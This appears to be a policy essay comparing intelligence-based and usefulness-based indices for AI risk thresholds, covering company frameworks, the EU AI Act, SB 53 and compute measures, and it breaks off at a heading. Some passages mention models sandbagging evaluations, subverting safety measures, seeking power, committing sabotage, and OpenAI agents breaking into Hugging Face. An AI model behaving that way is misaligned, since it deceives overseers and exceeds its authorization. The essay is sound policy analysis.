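# Should AI Risk Frameworks Be Keyed to Usefulness or to Intelligence?

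## What it means to key a safety policy to a measure

Companies that build advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which are written policies setting out which risks the developer tracks, when it must act, and what it will then do. Some governments write rules with the same structure. It is hard to specify when a developer must act because nobody can measure danger directly. Drafters therefore choose something they can measure, called the policy's index, and set a threshold, which is the value of the index at which the developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Keying a policy to an index means stating its thresholds in terms of that index.

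A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, is a simple case. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that, as Lawfare noted, no model had reached at the time. The index was computation, which is harmless in itself but stood in for whatever abilities a training run of that size might produce.

There are many other candidates, from exam scores to the length of task a model can finish, and most measure either general intelligence or usefulness. General intelligence is ability across many kinds of problem, whether or not anyone has a use for it. Usefulness is what a system gets done for the people who use it, measured in tasks finished, time or money saved, or work handed over. The choice between them hardly matters when both rise together. But suppose a developer has one model that answers graduate-level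 questions in every science and has no users yet, and another that does worse on every exam but handles refunds for four hundred retailers. A limit on exam scores would apply only to the science model, while a limit on hours of work handed over to AI would apply only to the refund system.

Which of those results is right depends on the threat model, an account of who or what would cause a specific harm, by what steps, and with what abilities. One developer may worry about an amateur who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and another about an agent (an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without being told each one) that copies itself onto outside servers. An index that is useful for one of these threats may be nearly worthless for the other.

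The choice of measure also determines how early a limit can apply. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for good results. They can track some measures during pretraining, such as pretraining loss, which records how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They can measure hours saved at work only once people are using a finished product.

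### General intelligence

The most exact definition comes from two researchers who later held senior posts at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered for humans and drew out one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

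$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, used in a wider sense than above that includes a person pushing buttons. Each μ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a job, as long as it returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and the factor in front of V is a weight that halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 100 bits has a weight of less than one part in 10^30. The agent's score is the sum of its weighted rewards over every computable environment.

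Legg and Hutter apply their measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and it is useless in all the others. A crude program that records which actions have paid off, takes the best-looking one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. This ranking is right for a theory of general intelligence, but it is a reason for caution in a safety policy, since a system that excelled only at designing pathogens would score as low as Deep Blue.

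Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward". The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the mathematics. The dispute matters to regulators because they care about one environment, the actual world, which is extremely complicated, and a formula that favours simple environments is unlikely to give it much weight.

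Policy debate mostly uses a looser idea of superintelligence. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any kind of mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence within a single domain, and *AI as IA* (2025) gives Deep Blue and AlphaZero, Google's program for go, chess and shogi, as examples. The general version requires some way to combine ability across domains. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension, so that one could rank all intelligent agents, and neither discusses this at length.

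If the assumption fails, the ranking that a threshold requires depends on a choice made before any measuring begins. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter in the French AI safety centre's online textbook, describes systems by how well they perform and across what share of tasks. In its example, one system has 90% performance on 30% of tasks and another has 60% performance on 70% of them. The broad system ranks higher if the two numbers are multiplied (42% to 27%), but the narrow one ranks higher by peak performance.

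Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, raises the deeper objection that intelligence has no unit and no zero. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a good objection, but a threshold requires only an order, so a rule such as "no mineral harder than 8" still works on the Mohs scale. However, frameworks also tend to need statements about distance, which an ordinal scale cannot support, such as how far a model is from the limit, how wide a safety margin is, or how fast the next model may improve.

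Psychologists can reply that a test score may be informative without being an amount of anything. In 1904, as Brock recounts, Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the others, and he inferred a common factor behind them all. Legg and Hutter add that standard tests give stable results and predict academic performance. They also warn that IQ is the wrong model for machines, because it compares each person with a reference group, and a reference group of machines would change with every advance in the technology.

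### Defining AI by its effects

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, started from the other end. Writing for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. A longer version gives three ways to qualify:

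- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.

A system can meet the definition while lacking many human abilities. Speeding up one important branch of science might be enough.

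Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. Even a reader who understands it could not use it as a threshold, because nobody can confirm a revolution until it is under way. This was not a problem for a funder choosing what to work on. The longer definition partly avoids the difficulty because it is based on what AI *could* do, and to that extent it is again a measure of ability.

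OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses a definition of this kind, describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also contains something close to a threshold. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The measure is therefore someone's estimate of how likely an economic outcome is. CeSIA asks which humans the definition refers to and which tasks count as economically valuable. In April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described new principles from the chief executive, Sam Altman, that put less weight on a future AGI and more on the present.

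Economic value can at least be measured in money. Brock cites press reports that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. But value depends on demand, so it can change while the system stays the same. Brock points out that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. Likewise, a model that can find flaws in banking software does not become safer when a price war halves its revenue.

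A proposal on an online AI safety forum would measure a system's "effectiveness" by what people can do with it, without using prices. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything the same person could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster. A tester could give people different systems, set them tasks with a time limit, and compare the results.

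The definition is cleaner than "economically valuable work", but it also fails to give the ordering that a threshold needs. If X speeds up audits and Y speeds up contracts, neither is at least as effective as the other. Results also vary with the person and the date. A specialist may get a great deal out of a system that a layperson cannot use at all. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, once gave its users a real advantage, but free tools now do the job better. The author proposes fixing a base year and asking what a person could do with the system plus the other technology of, say, 2020. Measuring effectiveness against a fixed year suits questions about danger, while measuring it against today's alternatives suits questions about which systems people will adopt. If a safety policy used today's alternatives, each model would score only slightly better than the last and might never reach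 the threshold, however far the whole field had advanced.

The proposal also treats usefulness as intelligence that a person can control. A system that ignores all instructions helps nobody, so it has no effectiveness, whatever it might do on its own. A system that almost always obeys but occasionally fails catastrophically still counts as highly effective. The author admits that the idea is vague and not ready to be measured, and says it is especially hard to know whether performance on safe tasks, the only kind anyone wants to test, predicts performance on unsafe ones.

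### The case for usefulness

AI systems harm people through what they do, not through their test scores. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this idea furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They argue that because humans have always gained power from tools, AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They regard "superintelligence" as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

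Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain from a gain in ability to an effect on society, in which both benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys the system. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the chain into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and warns that evaluating a model does not reveal whether the products built on it are useful. Each stage has its own speed limit, and many of these limits lie outside the technology. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the enormous cost of keeping it, and a more capable model would not change that.

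If this is right, an index of raw ability is a poor guide to when and where harm will occur, and a regulator would learn more by watching what people have handed over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose an index of use, however. They prefer to build resilience, so that institutions can absorb unpredicted shocks, and they think keeping AI under control is not particularly hard. They are also turning their own project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for when agents reach certain levels of ability, which they call "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact". This is a large concession, because if an ability is necessary for the harm, a regulator would get more notice by watching the ability than by watching the use.

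Narayanan and Kapoor note that nearly a year after "thinking" models came out, which work through a problem before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Their use shot up when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Use had trailed ability by months, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this change to the product closed much of the gap at once. Somebody who tracked only use would have had very little warning.

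### The case for general intelligence

An AI system can have an ability before anyone finds a use for it. A usefulness index can record only the uses that somebody has thought of and counted, which is a serious limitation if the worst dangers are ones nobody has listed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the risks of a rapid rise in AI ability, along with destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. No one can write a test for these unanticipated technologies, but a measure of general ability might still rise before they appear.

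A more contested argument is that very capable systems would seek power of their own accord. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates the reasoning that more power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lays out four premises: intelligence guarantees no particular final goals, so a very capable system need not care about human welfare; power is useful for most goals; developers may fail to remove the resulting tendency to seek power before they deploy the system; and a superhuman agent that sought power would be catastrophically dangerous. On this view, the hazard comes from the system's ability, regardless of how useful it is. The same paper also discusses sceptics who find little support for the claim about power, at least in a version strong enough to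 establish the conclusion. A policymaker who shares their doubts could not use this argument for an intelligence index but could still use the one about unlisted dangers.

Much of the dispute is about whether ability can turn into harm without passing through markets and institutions. Thompson, a journalist who admires the "normal technology" essay, asks what happens if it is wrong. He describes the rival view, in which AI learns to write its own code, each model builds a better one, and ability climbs steeply. That could happen inside one company, with no customers involved. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that self-improvement would not bypass the bottlenecks, because they lie outside the AI system. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow adoption without having shown that AI is normal, since today's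 pace of adoption reveals little about the world in fifty years.

Another critic accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but still fears that new abilities will quickly make AI dangerous in one field after another, and wants the power to restrict releases. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond by describing the drawbacks of such powers and proposing ways to build resilience without them. But resilience takes time to build, and somebody has to know when to start. The bottleneck argument is persuasive for slow harms that spread with adoption, and usefulness is the natural measure to watch for them. The argument is much weaker for harms that need only one capable system and one careless or hostile operator, because no institution has to adopt anything first.

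### Five tests for an index

These arguments don't settle which family of measures is better, so it makes sense to examine each index against the threat model it has to serve, mainly by asking five questions.

1. Does the index track the harm? As it rises, the harm in the threat model should become more likely, and it should not rise much for harmless reasons. Legg and Hutter's measure fails here for any narrow danger, as Deep Blue's score shows. Revenue fails whenever prices move and abilities do not.

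2. Does it give lead time, the interval between the index reaching its threshold and the harm becoming possible? The interval has to be longer than the safeguards take to put in place. If better security takes six months to install, three months' notice is not enough. Karnofsky's short definition gives no notice at all.

3. Can outsiders measure it? A regulator with access to training records can count arithmetic operations. The trigger in OpenAI's Charter is a forecast, and two honest forecasters could disagree about it indefinitely.

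4. Does it resist gaming? A developer can train a model on the very questions in a test, or hold back a product to keep a usage figure low. A model may also sandbag, that is, deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Even honest competition can distort an index: the forum author worries that a good test of effectiveness would speed up AI development, because researchers would compete to top it.

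5. What does it leave out? CeSIA lists several things that a score for performance and breadth misses, among them how autonomously a system works, how often it manages to subvert the safety measures around it, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the ability and the chance. A developer who leaves one of these out of the index has to cover it somewhere else in the framework.

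## What current safety policies and laws are keyed to

Current rules already mix measures of general intelligence with measures of usefulness, sometimes within a single threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, titles the relevant column of its policy "Capability or usage threshold".

### Company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still listed as current in December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known kinds of weapons. The higher one covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back the development of new weapons. For the higher threshold, Anthropic's notes describe a team with millions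 of dollars and some recent PhDs, developing a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

These are measures of usefulness to an attacker, although Anthropic applies them before any such use happens. They resemble the forum proposal for measuring "effectiveness". Like that proposal, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline, a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

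Another threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that sabotage by them could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors. Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a company could cross this threshold, or drop back below it, by changing a model's permissions without retraining it.

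The last threshold, for automated research and development (R&D), can be met in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. This measures usefulness. The second is if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress of "AI aggregate capabilities", and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. This measures the growth of general intelligence rather than its level. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

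An earlier version of the threshold compared AI with an entry-level researcher working remotely. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and keyed the threshold to the pace of progress. Readers then pointed out that the new wording could refer either to researchers' productivity or to AI capabilities, and in April Anthropic specified capabilities. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

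In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the decision in an amended share prospectus. According to the prospectus, the company based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. Counting expectations gives more lead time, because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts.

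Crossing a threshold also has milder consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated R&D, its own plans include logging all critical development work, doing ambitious security research, systematically testing its models' tendencies, and opening its reports to outside review. The recommendations are stricter and include security against well-resourced states, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

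Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached High for weapons if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reached High for cybersecurity if it could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. It reached High for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The Critical level for self-improvement replaced this measure of usefulness with full automation of AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth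 of the time it took in 2024.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 edition, the levels for biological and cyber risk applied if a model would help attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. One level for AI research applied if AI had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another if a model could, at comparable cost, fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. All three companies key their weapons thresholds to usefulness for an attacker. For AI research, all three use some mixture of how much work is handed to AI and how fast overall progress is.

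General intelligence has a further role in how developers test for these thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes three common methods:

- **Relative assessments** compare a new model with one already judged safe, often on broad exams in science and general knowledge. Developers can also use perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, on scientific text while training is still under way.
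- **Bottleneck assessments** test for a specific skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- **Threat simulations** give novices a harmless imitation of the dangerous task, with and without the model, and measure how much more often they succeed with it.

A developer might use these in order and skip the expensive human trials for a model clearly weaker than its predecessors. So in practice, developers often use a measure of general intelligence to decide whether to test how useful a model is to an attacker.

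### Laws

Lawmakers have borrowed from these frameworks. GovAI traces their influence in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws. The laws also rely on the amount of computation used in training, which company thresholds mostly avoid.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including testing, risk reduction and the reporting of serious incidents. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, using some criteria that concern the model itself, such as its size, benchmark results and autonomy, and others that concern its reach. The Act presumes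 a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission may also consider the number of individual users. A model could therefore come under the same duties because its training used a lot of computation or because many firms had adopted it.

A separate part of the Act regulates AI systems by their use, regardless of the model's general abilities. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams and helping to run critical infrastructure. Once the duties for these uses apply, they will cover a small, weak model that sorts CVs but not a far more capable one that writes poetry.

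SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer and must, among other duties, publish certain information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The company must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim, but it does not measure danger, so a small company with a very capable model has lighter duties than a large one with the same model.

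Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. The AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Brock's objection to measuring intelligence makes a limit on the rate of growth harder to write than a ceiling, which requires only a ranking of models.

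### Training compute as an index

Training compute has the unit and the zero that intelligence lacks. There are two common ways to count it. An engineer can start with the model, whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads in training, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Total compute C is therefore roughly

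$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N includes only those in use.

The engineer can also calculate the total number of operations from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. This method is particularly convenient for a regulator because a developer books the chips before training starts.

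*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains the appeal of using compute. Larger training runs had been producing more capable models, and many capabilities that help ordinary users, such as automated hacking for security testing, also help attackers. Regulators can know a model's training compute early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and advises regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changes. In this report's terms, compute is an input used as a proxy for general intelligence. It gives regulators good lead time but does not show which abilities a model has or how anyone will use it.

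The amount of compute used to train a model has become less certain. According to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, generating artificial training data, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and then 10^25 to train a small one that imitates it. The small model may inherit much of the large model's ability, but whether it passes a threshold depends on whether the law also counts the large model's training.

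Capability also depends on compute spent after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computation per attempt. Two users can therefore get different levels of capability from the same model, even though its training compute is fixed.

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold outdated, and no single number can solve both problems because they call for opposite changes. Chips become cheaper, so more developers reach the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. But better algorithms also let developers build the same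 capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years.

### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave new evidence that the threshold is becoming less effective. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, some of them with much less, including models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected faster gains as AI took over more of the research on them.

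Whether a law covers these models depends on how it measures training compute. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. If so, the two counts roughly match, and most of the year's Claude models are probably not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if one of its models had passed 10^26 operations. A commenter on the same post notes that the disclosure is consistent with this, since Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The company would then still need to publish a framework, but the duties attached to each frontier model would not cover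 its models below the threshold.

The disclosure changes less in Europe. The EU threshold is ten times lower, and the Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a model's total under the EU rules may be higher than Anthropic's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside California's definition but well within the EU's. The disclosure doesn't show that any leading Claude model used less than 10^25 operations, and the Commission could designate such a model anyway.

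In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law, SB 53, did not apply to this serious incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold.

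Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors. However, if efficiency triples each year, dividing the threshold by ten offsets only about two years of efficiency gains. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. On the day of the disclosure, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss, which would at least reflect gains from better pretraining algorithms.

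The disclosure is more troubling for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. As backslashN points out, one such plan was based on the assumption that developers could safely publish algorithmic advances because governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If smaller clusters can now train frontier models, governments have more clusters to monitor and the plan has less time to work.

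### Can a framework foresee the dangers?

Companies use thresholds for specific capabilities instead of compute, which invites a different objection. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that such thresholds protect only against dangers that somebody has already imagined. They wrote for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, though the views are their own. They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines that can be detected, get better at detecting them, and allow for those that remain hidden. Most of the frameworks they reviewed, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, tried to avoid the dangers that could be detected but largely ignored those that might remain hidden.

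Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the ability was not well enough understood. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. They propose that developers estimate the total risk, including an allowance for risks the developers have missed, and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits.

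They also treat the tests as unreliable. An evaluation shows only the minimum a model can do, and users may later get more out of it. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold. That evidence is weakest after a large jump in ability, when the developer most needs the test to work.

Developers have since addressed some of this. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic must now publish an overall risk assessment every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as a process that developers repeat, and recommends that experts examine any qualitatively new ability even when a model's benchmark scores are unremarkable. But somebody still has to notice each new danger in time to add it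 to the list, and Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for persuasion.

A better reply is that relative assessments offer some protection against dangers nobody has listed. If a new model is weaker in every area than one that millions of people have used without disaster, it is unlikely to have a catastrophic ability that the older model lacked. The objection still holds at the frontier, where the new model is stronger than any before it. The sensible response there is to set thresholds well below the level that seems dangerous and to require safeguards that do not depend on knowing the threat, such as close monitoring and secure storage of the model.

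The case for requiring a numerical estimate of unknown risks is less convincing. Collman and colleagues say that even a guess is worth stating because people can criticise and revise it, and they cite NASA's practice of publishing its estimates of catastrophic failure. But NASA can study earlier launches and failed components, while an AI developer has no comparable record for human extinction, so its estimate would mostly be its staff's opinion. Publishing the estimate would still be useful for exposing that opinion, but the estimate would be a poor trigger for a binding rule.

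### The rules compared

| Rule | Index | Type | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Help given to novices, or to expert teams developing new weapons | Usefulness to an attacker | Significant help to novices, or a substitute for scarce specialists |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI | Reliance, access, autonomy and subterfuge | Usefulness combined with ability | Sabotage that could plausibly make a catastrophe much more likely |
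| Anthropic: automated R&D | Research staff replaced, or pace of AI progress | Usefulness, or growth in general intelligence | Replacement of all researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace linked to automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 edition | Help to attackers, automated hacking, help to researchers | Mostly usefulness | "High" or "Critical" level in any category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 edition | Help to attackers, speed and automation of AI research | Mostly usefulness | A critical capability level |
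| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Training compute, with further criteria including business users | Stand-in for general intelligence, plus usefulness | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Purpose of the system | Use | A purpose on the list |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and company revenue | Stand-in for general intelligence, plus company size | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue |
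| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Growth in capabilities | Growth in general intelligence | A government limit on the rate of growth |

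## Measuring general intelligence

A limit on how fast capabilities grow, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, needs a direct measure of capability, because training compute is only a proxy. Researchers can fit one score to a model's results on many benchmarks, test the model with a battery based on human intelligence tests, or measure how well it predicts text (its pretraining loss). In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over whether pretraining loss should be used to set a limit for the whole industry.

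### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and it stops being informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A safety policy with a threshold of 95% on MMLU would never have applied to any model, however capable.

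Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get round this by joining benchmarks together. Their work was a collaboration between the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI now runs a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores climb as ability rises. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is then

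$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(\theta_m - D_b)}}$$

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model with ability far below the benchmark's difficulty scores near zero (or near chance, on a multiple-choice test), a model with ability equal to the difficulty scores 50%, and a model with ability far above it scores near 100%. For example, suppose a hard benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an easy one has a difficulty of 120, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 27% on the hard benchmark and 88% on the easy one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% and 95%. The two models' scores differ by 23 percentage points on the hard benchmark but only 7 on the easy one.

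Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores. The original paper used about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The models need not have taken the same tests. If an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new one took B and C, their scores on B help put all three benchmarks on one scale. With enough overlaps like this, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. It is also cheap, because it reuses results that other people have already paid for.

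The size of a point on the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scale for every other model. Ho and colleagues used a different scale in their paper, on which the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That distance is about 13 points on Epoch AI's public scale.

Even so, the index partly answers Brock's complaint that intelligence scores give an order but no distances. In the example above, ten extra points multiply the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected failure rate) by about 2.7 on both the hard benchmark and the easy one. A ten-point gap therefore means the same thing anywhere on the scale, unlike a step on the Mohs scale. But the S-curve is an assumption. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, so a statement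 such as "progress has doubled in speed" depends partly on the curve the statisticians chose.

### How much one factor explains

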